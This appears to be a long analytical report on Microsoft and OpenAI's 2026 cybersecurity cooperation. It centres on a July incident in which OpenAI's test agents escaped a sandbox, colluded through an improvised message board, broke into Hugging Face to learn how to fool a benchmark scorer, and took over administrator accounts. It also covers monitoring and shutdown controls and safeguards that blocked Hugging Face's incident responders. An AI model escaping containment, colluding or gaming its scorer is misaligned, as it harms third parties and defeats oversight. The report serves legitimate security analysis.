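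The model card presents the change as a rise from 88.4% to 95.95%. The rule that Wang and colleagues published, which requires the input to trigger the described flaw, is closest to the second row. If Microsoft's May score followed that rule, the gain was about two percentage points rather than seven and a half. The security company depthfirst argues in *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1* that differences near the top may reflect tuning for the benchmark more than better security, partly because some of the remaining failures come from faults in the tasks. It recommends harder tests such as *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026), which uses 920 flaws to test discovery, proof and repair together.

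The lower cost may matter more than the score because Microsoft has a lot of code and keeps changing it. On the same budget, a system that costs half as much can scan twice as much code, or the same code twice as often.

The new model is weak at building exploits by itself. It scored zero on all three parts of ExploitGym, where OpenAI had reported 39.5% for GPT-5.5-Cyber in June. Some of that may reflect refusal rather than inability, because Microsoft trained the model, its first for security, not to carry out offensive tasks and set it to be cautious with ambiguous requests. According to the model card, permissive security models carry a greater risk of misuse. OpenAI, meanwhile, was training its security models to refuse less. If Microsoft's staff need exploits, they need another company's model, which they could get through TAC, among other ways.

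Microsoft introduced Project Perception on the same day. MDASH looks for flaws in code, and Perception checks whether they matter on a customer's network. Its "red" agents look for routes an attacker could take, "blue" agents investigate and decide which risks are serious, and "green" agents write and install fixes. For a clinic, a red agent might find that outsiders can reach the upload form, and a green agent might then update the booking program.

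TechRadar's *Microsoft introduces its first agent-powered cybersecurity model and Project Perception AI patching* points out that the green agents change live systems as part of their normal work, so a sandbox can't contain their mistakes. A bad midday update could stop a clinic from receiving referrals. Weston said Microsoft expected customers to grant the agents independence gradually, and that the company still had to "earn the right" to make them more autonomous.

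### Claude Mythos Preview and Microsoft's development process

Microsoft was more open about its use of Anthropic's restricted model. In April it reported testing Claude Mythos Preview on CTI-REALM, its attack-detection benchmark. It gave no scores, but it has not disclosed even that much about testing any restricted OpenAI model. Microsoft also told CRN that it had credited an Anthropic researcher who used Claude with finding one flaw fixed in the April update. A similar credit for a Microsoft engineer using GPT-5.5-Cyber would be the simplest evidence that TAC had produced results.

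As it had planned in April, Microsoft made AI part of how it writes software. By late July, according to Kim, all full-time employees could run MDASH from their laptops, and Windows developers had begun adding it to the automated checks that code passes through before release. The Windows team wrote in a July post that AI suggests fixes, looks for related mistakes elsewhere and picks the tests that a change is most likely to affect, while people review the code. In these accounts, neither Kim nor the Windows team said whether Claude Mythos Preview does any of this. Kim mentioned Mythos only as an example when saying that MDASH isn't tied to a particular model.

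### The updates grow tenfold

The Windows post warned customers to expect more fixes in each update, and five days later they got them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Shatters Patch Tuesday Record With 974 CVE Fixes in September 2026* (2026) gives the monthly counts from April to September, and Otto (2026), in *Microsoft fixes over 1,000 vulnerabilities in November Patch Tuesday*, gives those for October and November:

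| Month (2026) | Flaws fixed |
| --- | --- |
| April | 164 |
| May | 120 |
| June | 200 |
| July | 570 |
| August | 400 |
| September | 974 |
| October | 1,413 |
| November | 1,094 |

Counts of Microsoft's vulnerability fixes vary with what people include, but the increase is clear either way. CyberScoop's *Microsoft discloses ‘the mother of all’ vulnerability loads, tripling June’s previous record* (2026) gives a total of 622 for July. A year earlier, Microsoft had averaged around 100 fixes a month, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities* (2026). By November it had released more than 5,100 in 2026, about four times as many as in 2020, its previous record year.

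AI is very probably the main cause of the increase in patches. Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026) reports that Microsoft credits language models for the volume. A lower threshold for fixing flaws could also have raised the number, but Microsoft's *A note on this month's Patch Tuesday* (2026) said in May that the company was not changing its criteria.

Crediting the rise to the partnership is much harder. According to the same note, the growth was "not driven by any one model", and outside researchers were using AI to find similar flaws. At most 14 of the 120 flaws fixed in May (about 12%) were on Microsoft's published list of MDASH finds. The big jump came in July, which is consistent with an effect from the April exchange, but equally consistent with the wider use of MDASH, Microsoft's access to Claude Mythos Preview and the arrival of stronger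 ordinary models.

### Does repair keep pace with discovery?

The monthly figures count fixes as well as discoveries, and they show that Microsoft's own repairs became much faster. They don't include the number of confirmed flaws still waiting for a fix, so that number could be growing even in a record month.

Customers are the more obvious bottleneck. Companies often test updates before installing them, in case a fix breaks other software, and Krebs on Security reported in October that the large updates were putting extra strain on their security teams. Some updates also require a restart, which is awkward for a clinic that takes bookings all day. TechInformed cites a 2026 Verizon report which found that organisations had fixed only 26% of critical flaws, defined as those on the US government's list of flaws known to be exploited. That figure covers software from many companies, but organisations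 have the most reason to fix these flaws quickly.

So far, attacks have not risen as fast as discoveries. Satnam Narang of the security company Tenable told CyberScoop (2026) that AI was "creating larger haystacks, but it isn't finding more needles". By October, the government had added only 26 Microsoft flaws to its list that year. Across all software makers, about 95,000 flaws had received CVE numbers by November, and the list had grown by 217.

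That is reassuring about the average flaw, but the list includes only attacks that someone has noticed, and a flaw may be missing because Microsoft fixed it before attackers could exploit it. Some of the finds were also serious. Childs (2026), in *The November 2026 Security Update Review*, counted 30 flaws in the November update that could let an attack spread between machines without anyone clicking on anything, after 59 in October. Another critical flaw was in Azure OpenAI, the service through which Microsoft sells OpenAI's models. It could have let someone without an account change workflows or disrupt the service.

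Attackers were already exploiting only one of November's flaws when Microsoft released the fixes. Childs, who works for a programme that buys flaws from researchers and reports them, doesn't think this means there are fewer attacks. He thinks AI is better at using a patch to find the flaw it fixes than at finding new flaws in closed-source software. If he is right, a company that releases a thousand fixes a month also gives attackers a lead on each flaw. Microsoft still has to publish the fixes, because leaving the flaws in place would be worse, but customers who take weeks to install them may be less protected than the number of fixes suggests.

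## April to October 2026: Microsoft's promise to protect OpenAI, and the July breach

Microsoft's promise to help protect OpenAI has left almost no public record, unlike its search for flaws, which produced public CVE numbers. This is partly because companies rarely announce the break-ins they prevent. The nearest thing to a public test of the promise came in July 2026, when OpenAI's own models gained administrator access to part of its research systems after breaking into another company, Hugging Face.

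### What an AI company has to protect

Model weights are the most valuable target. A thief who copies them has the model permanently, and can run it without OpenAI's classifier and retrain it to refuse fewer requests. The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares its AI safety infrastructure for "advanced AI"* explains that models have to be accessible online to be useful, for research as well as for ChatGPT, so OpenAI can't simply keep the weights offline.

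OpenAI also has to protect the research systems where it trains and tests models, the cloud services they run on, its staff's accounts and its customers' data. In a description of its security for partner countries, OpenAI lists physical security, insiders, the supply chain and advanced cyberattacks among the risks it has to address. The supply chain includes software from other companies, which was relevant to the July breach.

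A cloud company normally secures the buildings, the machines and the software that keeps customers apart. The customer secures what it runs on those machines and decides who can use it. Microsoft also sells security products and employs people who track attackers, so it could do more for OpenAI than an ordinary cloud company.

| What needs protecting | What Microsoft could plausibly do | What remains OpenAI's job |
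| --- | --- | --- |
| Model weights | Secure the Azure machines that store and run them | Decide which people and programs may copy them |
| Research systems | Supply monitoring tools and test the defences | Decide what a model can reach during training and tests |
| Cloud services | Run and repair Azure | Set up its own part correctly, and manage its other clouds |
| Staff accounts | Run the sign-in service and flag odd logins | Grant and remove access |
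| Customers' data | Guard what passes through Azure | Guard what its own servers handle |

Microsoft was probably doing some of this before April. Maginative's older article *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure* describes OpenAI's research systems as built on Azure. OpenAI used Entra ID, Microsoft's sign-in service, to check identities and detect unusual behaviour. If OpenAI still does, Microsoft already had a large part in protecting staff accounts.

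Directions on Microsoft (2026) reports that since June, servers run by OpenAI can handle some requests to Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Microsoft's office programs. Microsoft's own servers remain the default, but a referral letter that a clinic's receptionist asks Copilot to summarise could end up on a server run by OpenAI. By 24 July, three days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, Microsoft had enabled the option for eligible business customers, whose administrators can switch it off. Microsoft has promised these customers that their data is safe, so it has a direct interest in OpenAI's security.

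### Microsoft's own record

Microsoft's own defences had failed badly not long before it offered to help protect OpenAI. In mid-2023, hackers linked to China read the email of senior US officials, including the commerce secretary. They had obtained one of the secret keys that Microsoft's systems use to confirm that a user has signed in, which let them pose as the owners of the accounts. Microsoft learned of the breach only when the State Department noticed it and told the company.

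In April 2024, the US Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of government officials and private experts, concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion and that the company's security culture was inadequate and needed an overhaul. Microsoft still did not know how the hackers had got the key, and the Board criticised the company for leaving an inaccurate explanation uncorrected for months.

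By then Microsoft had suffered another serious intrusion. In November 2023, hackers from Russia's foreign intelligence service guessed the password of an old test account that didn't require a second proof of identity. They used the account to reach the email of Microsoft's senior leaders and some of its security staff. Microsoft detected the intrusion in January 2024, and later said the hackers had used information from the emails to access some of its source code.

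Microsoft began the Secure Future Initiative (SFI) in November 2023, the same month the Russian hackers broke in. After the Board's report, it expanded the programme and tied part of its senior executives' pay to security. By April 2025, according to Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025), it had put in the equivalent of 34,000 engineers working full time for 11 months. Microsoft calls SFI the largest cybersecurity engineering project in history. Thurrott's *Microsoft Delivers an SFI Progress Report* dismissed a similar claim because Microsoft had not paused development of its main products to fix their security, as it had 22 years earlier, but described the company as sincere about improving.

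The latest results are from July 2026. Three of SFI's objectives had reached their target, three were close and twelve had made significant progress, according to Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026). Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026) gives some figures:

- Sign-in methods that resist phishing protect 99.97% of the pairings between a user and a device at Microsoft.
- Microsoft has removed 1.4 million unused apps and cut off public access to more than 732,000 resources.
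- It has more than 350 automatic detections for signs of an attack, over 100 of them added this year.
- A new system of AI agents examines a cloud service's code, settings and network together, looking for weaknesses that become dangerous only in combination. Microsoft's engineers confirmed more than 90% of its findings.

Several of these measures address the weaknesses behind the earlier intrusions. Better sign-in protection and the removal of forgotten apps would have made the Russian hackers' work much harder, but the hackers needed only one account. If Microsoft has a million pairings of users and devices, 99.97% coverage would leave 300 unprotected, and it is unclear whether the figure includes forgotten test accounts. Microsoft also sets the targets and measures its own progress.

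The best argument for trusting Microsoft's defenders is their experience. Intelligence services that would want OpenAI's weights have already attacked Microsoft, and few companies see as many attacks on as many customers. Microsoft and OpenAI had also worked together against hackers before. Hickman's *Microsoft and OpenAI share how they are protecting users against cybercriminals* describes how the two companies tracked groups linked to Russia, North Korea and China that used AI models to research victims and write code.

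A less obvious reason for doubt is that giving Microsoft's staff access to more of OpenAI's systems also lets an intruder at Microsoft reach more of them. Microsoft already holds rights to OpenAI's weights and runs the models on its own machines, so part of this risk existed anyway. OpenAI is probably still safer with Microsoft's help, provided OpenAI limits what Microsoft's accounts can open.

### The July breach

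The breach began while OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, an exploit-building benchmark. They included GPT-5.6 Sol, but the main one was a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI had switched off many of the usual safeguards to see what the models could do, and ran the models in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep them off the internet. The models got out through previously unknown flaws in another company's software, which OpenAI used to supply them with approved programs.

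The technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August gives the dates:

| Date (2026) | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, but on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders find that agents have taken over the software service |
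| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses a security incident |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether its own data is affected |
| 19 July | OpenAI's monitoring tool detects suspicious activity in its research systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects that activity with Hugging Face |
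| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its part publicly |

OpenAI missed several chances to prevent the intrusion. On 27 June, responders traced the alert to an ExploitGym run. Network scanning probably looked less alarming than usual because the test asks models to hack. On 5 July they did treat the activity as a security incident, closing the known routes and rebuilding the service, but the leaders in charge of the response did not know how much the agents had been communicating. By 8 July the agents were back on the internet. The agents that attacked Hugging Face came from runs that OpenAI started after it resumed testing, so a longer pause would have prevented that attack.

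The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took passwords and other credentials, and downloaded four private code repositories. In less than 13 hours, they went from running code in one small part of the system to having administrator-level access in several parts. They also used a customer's account at another, unnamed company to store material.

Then, on 19 July, agents gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own cloud infrastructure and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials belonging to its security monitoring tool, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI says the incident did not affect customer data or its products, and it does not report the loss of any model weights. It treats this activity as separate from the events that led to the Hugging Face breach. This activity matters more to Microsoft's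 promise than that breach does, because it happened on the infrastructure of the company Microsoft had said it would help protect.

Hugging Face noticed the breach before OpenAI did, just as the victim of Microsoft's 2023 intrusion noticed before Microsoft. Forlini writes in Fortune that OpenAI did not know its agents had breached Hugging Face until a week afterwards (Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). In the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta said that their models had also broken into real systems during tests.

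### What the outside investigators found

OpenAI invited two staff members of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to study the agents' behaviour. The three spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and written reasoning. They published their results in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on the same day as OpenAI's report.

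They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Most had impossible tasks, because some ExploitGym tasks contain flaws that nobody can exploit in the intended way. OpenAI's analysis supports this. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed.

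The investigators found that the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. This corrected OpenAI's statement in July that they did it to get the test's solutions. Within hours of finding each other, the agents had worked out how to produce the right answer to any task, but their reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to check how they had got it. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

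Some agents declined to take part, while others recognised the problem and went ahead anyway. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes one agent that reasoned it should not harm real infrastructure and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent took this as permission.

The investigation's independence was limited. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except the scope and terms of the work. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions beyond what the report notes. METR also acknowledges that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future influenced some of its judgements in drafting. The records were so long that the investigators relied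 heavily on AI agents to read them, and METR describes these agents as often unreliable.

In an online discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, one commenter blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms and wanted investigators to have the kind of access and editorial independence that the US transport safety board has after a plane crash. METR itself has asked for more, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. It wants outsiders to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and judge whether a company's fixes address the causes.

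The investigation's most serious limit for judging the April promise is that it excluded the break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure and all of OpenAI's plans for responding to it. It therefore provides good evidence about why the agents behaved as they did, but almost none about how well anyone was defending OpenAI.

### Where Microsoft was

OpenAI does not mention Microsoft in its technical report. It names CrowdStrike, a competitor of Microsoft, as an outside adviser that helped check its findings and identify improvements. OpenAI also does not mention Microsoft in its first disclosure (OpenAI (2026)), which it updated on 28 and 29 July, or in its further statements of 7, 18 and 26 August and 1 September.

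This silence is weaker evidence than it seems. OpenAI wrote that its advisers "included" CrowdStrike, so there were probably others. If Microsoft had been helping to defend the affected systems, it would have been a poor choice to check why the defence failed. Microsoft engineers could also have helped with repairs without OpenAI mentioning it in a public report.

Microsoft may not have hosted the systems that the agents took over. OpenAI doesn't name the cloud provider, but the identifier it gives for one compromised machine has the format Amazon uses for its virtual servers. That suggests at least part of the research environment ran on Amazon's cloud. If so, Microsoft couldn't have monitored that machine as its host, and could have protected it only if the April promise covered computers OpenAI rented from other providers. The companies had not made clear whether it did.

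OpenAI also does not say who made the monitoring tool that raised the alerts. It could have been Microsoft's Defender or a competitor's product. If it was Defender, Microsoft's technology would have contributed to the discovery.

Two Microsoft executives commented on the breach, but in their reported remarks neither described any part Microsoft had played in the response. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, told the Financial Times that the breach was an important lesson and a warning sign, according to a Chinese summary of the interview, 凤凰网科技's *微软AI负责人谈OpenAI“失控”事件* (2026). Hayete Gallot, who leads its security business, said attackers already had such models and that Microsoft had no choice but to keep improving its own technology for defenders.

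Microsoft's announcement of its July SFI report doesn't mention OpenAI, even though the companies had linked the April exchange to SFI. Microsoft and OpenAI signed OpenAI's open letter, *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, but so did more than a hundred other organisations, including CrowdStrike and Hugging Face. None of these documents gives an example of work Microsoft did to keep its promise, such as stopping an attack, finding a weakness in OpenAI's systems or assigning a team.

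### Intruders from outside and models from inside

Defending a company against intruders and containing its own models require many of the same measures, including strict limits on what each account can open, separation between networks, and alarms that somebody acts on. The security company Trend Micro compares an agent that goes off course by itself to an insider threat, such as an employee who misuses their access, but says the agent acts far faster than a person could.

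The comparison is useful, but the July breach was harder to defend against than a theft by an outsider. OpenAI's agents didn't have to find a way in, because they started on OpenAI's computers, with credentials it had given them so they could install software. They had also been told to hack something, so defenders had to distinguish the hacking OpenAI wanted from the hacking it did not. That requires knowing which tests are running and what each is supposed to access. OpenAI's researchers know this, but Microsoft's security staff would have to learn it from them.

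The booking example roughly illustrates the difference. The researcher who found the flaw involving overlong file names tested her exploit on her own laptop. If a thief stole the laptop, a good security firm might help. Suppose she had instead built a program to attack her copy, and it had abandoned the test as too hard and searched a clinic's server for answers. The firm might still spot the traffic, but she designed the program and chose its goal, so she, not the firm, has to change them.

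OpenAI treats these as separate problems in its own rules. Its Preparedness Framework lists safeguards against misaligned models, which pursue goals their makers did not intend, under a different heading from security controls. In September, OpenAI made a related distinction between attackers who misuse a model and a model that takes unauthorised actions by itself, and said it has to guard against the second during development as well as after release.

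Microsoft's promise probably did not cover containment. The reported wording is about protecting OpenAI's models, and it is hard to read that as protecting other companies from them. OpenAI was also responsible for designing tests, training models and deciding when to stop a run, and there is no sign that it shared those responsibilities.

On a plain reading, Microsoft's promise to help protect OpenAI's infrastructure covers the events of 19 July, unless the research systems were outside the arrangement. An administrator account in the wrong hands is a security failure whether a person or a model is using it. The breach shows that OpenAI's research infrastructure still had serious weaknesses three months after the promise, but it does not show that Microsoft broke that promise. Microsoft may have looked for these weaknesses and missed them, or OpenAI may not have acted on Microsoft's advice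 in time, but it seems more likely that Microsoft had not been asked to look there.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI stopped the ExploitGym tests as soon as it understood the alert of 19 July, and removed the software service from the test environment. On 25 July it shut down the research model mainly responsible for the breach. Hugging Face, the victim, had been investigating with open-source models. OpenAI also admitted it to TAC, the programme that included Microsoft.

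OpenAI added further restrictions on 7 August, when it could no longer rule out that its next model, Astra, had reached the Critical level. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) lists stronger encryption and protection for model weights, isolated test environments and tighter limits on networks and tools. OpenAI paused any work with Astra that did not yet meet these requirements.

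On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed that the company had also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. OpenAI held back its largest planned run for longer and restarted it on 28 August. Also on 18 August, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework.

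The main changes to the research systems are these:

- *Isolation:* Untrusted code from a model has to run inside a virtual machine, with separate network limits on the sandbox and on the wider group of computers, so that one failure does not open a way out.
- *Internet access:* High-risk tests can't reach the internet, directly or through another service. Some can use a store of saved pages.
- *Monitoring:* Automatic detectors inspect a model's internal activity as it works and pass anything suspicious to more capable systems, which read its reasoning and actions. OpenAI estimates that this adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it monitors.
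- *Shutdown:* OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of the system finding a problem. In the most serious cases, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, or they are expected to pause the work.
- *Testing:* OpenAI is building tools that use its own models to attack its research systems regularly and find weaknesses.

Pausing the agents an hour after detection would have been soon enough to limit the damage in July, when they took nearly 13 hours to spread through Hugging Face's systems. But that depends on how soon the monitoring detects a problem. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but OpenAI now knows what this misbehaviour looked like, and a new kind would be a harder test.

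OpenAI has also changed how it trains models, rewarding them for stopping safely or reporting that a task is broken. It tested two models on the hardest ExploitGym tasks, in a setup similar to the one it later used for GPT-6 Cyber. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, targeted off-limits systems in 56% of runs, and Astra did so in none. The change in training matters because, as Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports, researchers think better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

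Microsoft could help with much of the security work. It runs isolated virtual machines for millions of customers, and the AI system described in its July SFI report looks for combinations of weaknesses like those OpenAI's agents exploited. OpenAI could give that system a copy of its research environment to search, then publish how many serious weaknesses it found. OpenAI does not assign Microsoft any of the work in the plan it published in August.

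## August to December 2026: who gets the strongest models first

OpenAI's case for giving restricted models to companies such as Microsoft is that defenders need a head start. The argument has four premises:

1. The models find and exploit flaws faster than people do.
2. Attackers will soon have models that are about as good.
3. Defenders who get the models early can repair their systems before then.
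4. Vetting keeps attackers from getting the models early too.

For the clinics' booking program, this means an approved engineer finds the missing length check, the company sends out a patch, and the clinics install it before a thief has a model that could find the flaw. If attackers were many years behind, OpenAI could keep such a model to itself until it had better safeguards. If the clinics never install the patch, early access mostly reveals more ways to attack them.

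### What Astra can do

The newest evidence on capability is the UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December. Zero Energy is a simulated network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. The institute planted a weak route into its earlier networks for models to find, but not into this one. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the institute built it over five months with SpecterOps, one of the first 17 participants in OpenAI's programme, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design.

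| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that some news coverage compared those five hours with the five months spent building the test, rather than with the time a person would need to pass it. The cost is a better guide to whether the model beats people, since $168 probably wouldn't pay a professional penetration tester for half a day.

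The institute reports that both Astra models treated the network as a research problem, forming hypotheses, running experiments and building or repairing their own tools. It says it had not seen models do this in its networks before.

The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than the institute intended, although they still had no passwords. This was like a thief already controlling a receptionist's computer at one of the clinics. No security staff were watching. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users. The institute had also switched off OpenAI's cyber safeguards, so a member of the public using GPT-6.2 Astra would not get the same help.

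The institute concluded that its results support OpenAI's Critical rating, because the models devised and carried out a new attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. The test is weaker evidence about zero-day exploits for real software, since it used one simulated network.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* fills part of that gap with a set of challenges called FrontierCyber, which uses real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the highest category, Elite. Both did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, so the labels are only a rough guide to what is difficult for a model. Astra at least doubled the earlier model's score in each of the lower three categories. There now seems to be a strong case that these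 models are fast and cheap enough to change the work of both attackers and defenders.

### How long the lead lasts

Attackers can't count on using OpenAI's models without its safeguards, so their most dependable alternative is an open-weight model. Epoch AI estimated in October that such models trail the best closed ones by six to seven months in cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* bases the estimate on GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that has the highest score of any open-weight model on Epoch AI's index of cyber ability.

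Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a May estimate that put the average gap across all skills at four months, so the lead in cybersecurity may be a little longer than in other skills. The AI Security Institute has also measured the gap and found it narrower than in 2025, when open-weight models lagged by six to ten months. It cautioned that its result did not predict whether open-weight models would match the more recent jumps by Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

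OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. If open-weight models continue to trail by the same gap in cybersecurity, one of similar skill would arrive in May or June 2027. This projection is rough because progress can be sudden. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, failed every run on Zero Energy, and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run four months later.

Anthropic thinks the head start it gave defenders in April has already ended. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) write that models comparable to Claude Mythos Preview "have now arrived". Their evidence is that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, is good at building complete exploits by itself. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, four to five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

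That seems to conflict with Epoch AI's estimate, because six or seven months before GLM-5.3's release would be January or February, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The two findings are compatible if GLM-5.3 can do the same kinds of things less reliably. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in drawing attention to its rival's risks, but the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation separately judged GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

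Some security writers had dismissed the idea of a lead much earlier. Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* appeared the same week that the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the US, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) issued a joint warning about AI. It agreed with them that nobody could keep powerful offensive abilities from malicious users any longer. I would put it less strongly, because a few months' lead is plenty for a company that can patch its software in a week, though it is of little use to a water utility that replaces its control systems every twenty years.

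A defender's head start is also shorter than the gap between the models, because it begins only when the defender can use the new model properly. OpenAI's Blue customers were still getting standard refusals on GPT-6.2 Astra in November. If they have to wait two months for fewer refusals, they lose roughly a third of the lead.

### Whether defenders can repair in time

Defenders found many flaws in the months they had. Fasano and colleagues report that Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted programme, found more than 10,000 in critical software. Microsoft's monthly updates grew about tenfold between May and October. In September, Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers had been releasing patches at record rates since June, and that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks.

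However, as with Microsoft's updates, each fix can also point attackers to the flaw. Mozilla publishes changes to Firefox's source code before the updated browser reaches users, leaving a period called the patch gap. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) tested whether GLM-5.3 could exploit this gap.

GLM-5.3 had only the information available when each version of Firefox came out. It read the upcoming fixes, identified the flaws they repaired and built a web page that attacked browsers without the fix. When someone opened the page, it read a file from their computer and sent it to the attacker, without the victim having to click on anything. The model succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October, at a cost of about $1,000 each, and its fastest attempt took 12 hours.

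Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work, including early tests and a realistic offline copy of the environment, so an ordinary criminal couldn't have started from nothing with $1,000. The attacks on the newest versions needed a second, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla patched on 27 October. Similar attacks on Chrome failed. But the researchers got no refusals from any company that hosted GLM-5.3, and an attacker could reuse much of their preparation.

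The result matters for the head start because it applies to a defender whose only mistake is releasing fixes slowly. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping security fixes private until they are ready to ship. They do not claim that open-weight models favour attackers overall.

Martin summarises a more general explanation from Dave Chismon of the NCSC for why defenders might not keep up. An attacker's program gets a clear signal, because the exploit works or it doesn't. A defender's program often has no such signal, and it acts on systems that people are using. An agent that installs a bad update on a clinic's booking server causes the kind of disruption it was supposed to prevent. A person therefore has to weigh each action and take responsibility for it, which limits how much a faster model can speed up the work.

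By late autumn, the NCSC had seen a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). Attackers were using agent software designed for authorised testing, together with cheap open models or access bought from illegal resellers. The agency said none of the weaknesses the attackers exploited were new.

The NCSC's finding weakens the argument for early access. A restricted model helps most with undiscovered flaws, but these attackers were getting in through weaknesses defenders already knew about. Giving Astra to Microsoft a few months earlier would not have helped a company that hadn't installed last year's updates. It might have prevented other attacks that can't be counted, but the finding suggests that spending money on fixing known flaws could do at least as much good.

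There was also a series of critical vulnerability disclosures in October, which some people called "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that incident responders were strained, and interprets this as a sign that the system was working. That interpretation is fair, but strained responders would have little capacity to handle a worse month.

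### Vetting, and the people it shuts out

By September, OpenAI had approved 2,000 organisations and workspaces for Daybreak, according to its *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026). The announcement doesn't give the number of applicants OpenAI rejected or later removed for misuse, which would be better evidence of whether vetting works. Restricted models can still reach outsiders, as happened in April, when someone outside Project Glasswing gained access to Mythos Preview within weeks of its announcement.

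Access could also leak through the illegal resellers that the NCSC mentions. If a reseller is passing on an approved customer's access, vetting has failed. If the reseller has only an ordinary account, the buyer still has to get past the model's normal refusals.

Even perfect vetting can't stop an attacker who gets a good enough model elsewhere. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to bypass GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards on. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports on a test by the non-profit SaferAI in which the older GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber tasks.

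Vetting therefore protects people only while the restricted models are well ahead of the unrestricted ones. Meanwhile, refusals hinder honest defenders who haven't applied for access or are waiting for an answer.

Hugging Face ran into this during the July breach, according to its 16 July disclosure, which Willison (2026) quotes in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*. Its staff first tried to analyse the attack logs with commercial AI models through their makers' APIs. The logs contained real attack commands and exploits, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, which it ran on its own servers.

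OpenAI's agents, whose refusals had been reduced for the test, could therefore write exploits that Hugging Face, their victim, couldn't get a commercial model to read. Hugging Face did not name the providers that had blocked it, and Willison was guessing when he suggested they were Anthropic and OpenAI.

Willison argues that restrictions meant to make people safer may be doing the opposite, since Chinese open-weight models appear to have none and anyone can train away any that remain. Hugging Face's experience supports his argument, but the company has the skill and hardware to run a large model itself, and a clinic in the same position would have had no model to use.

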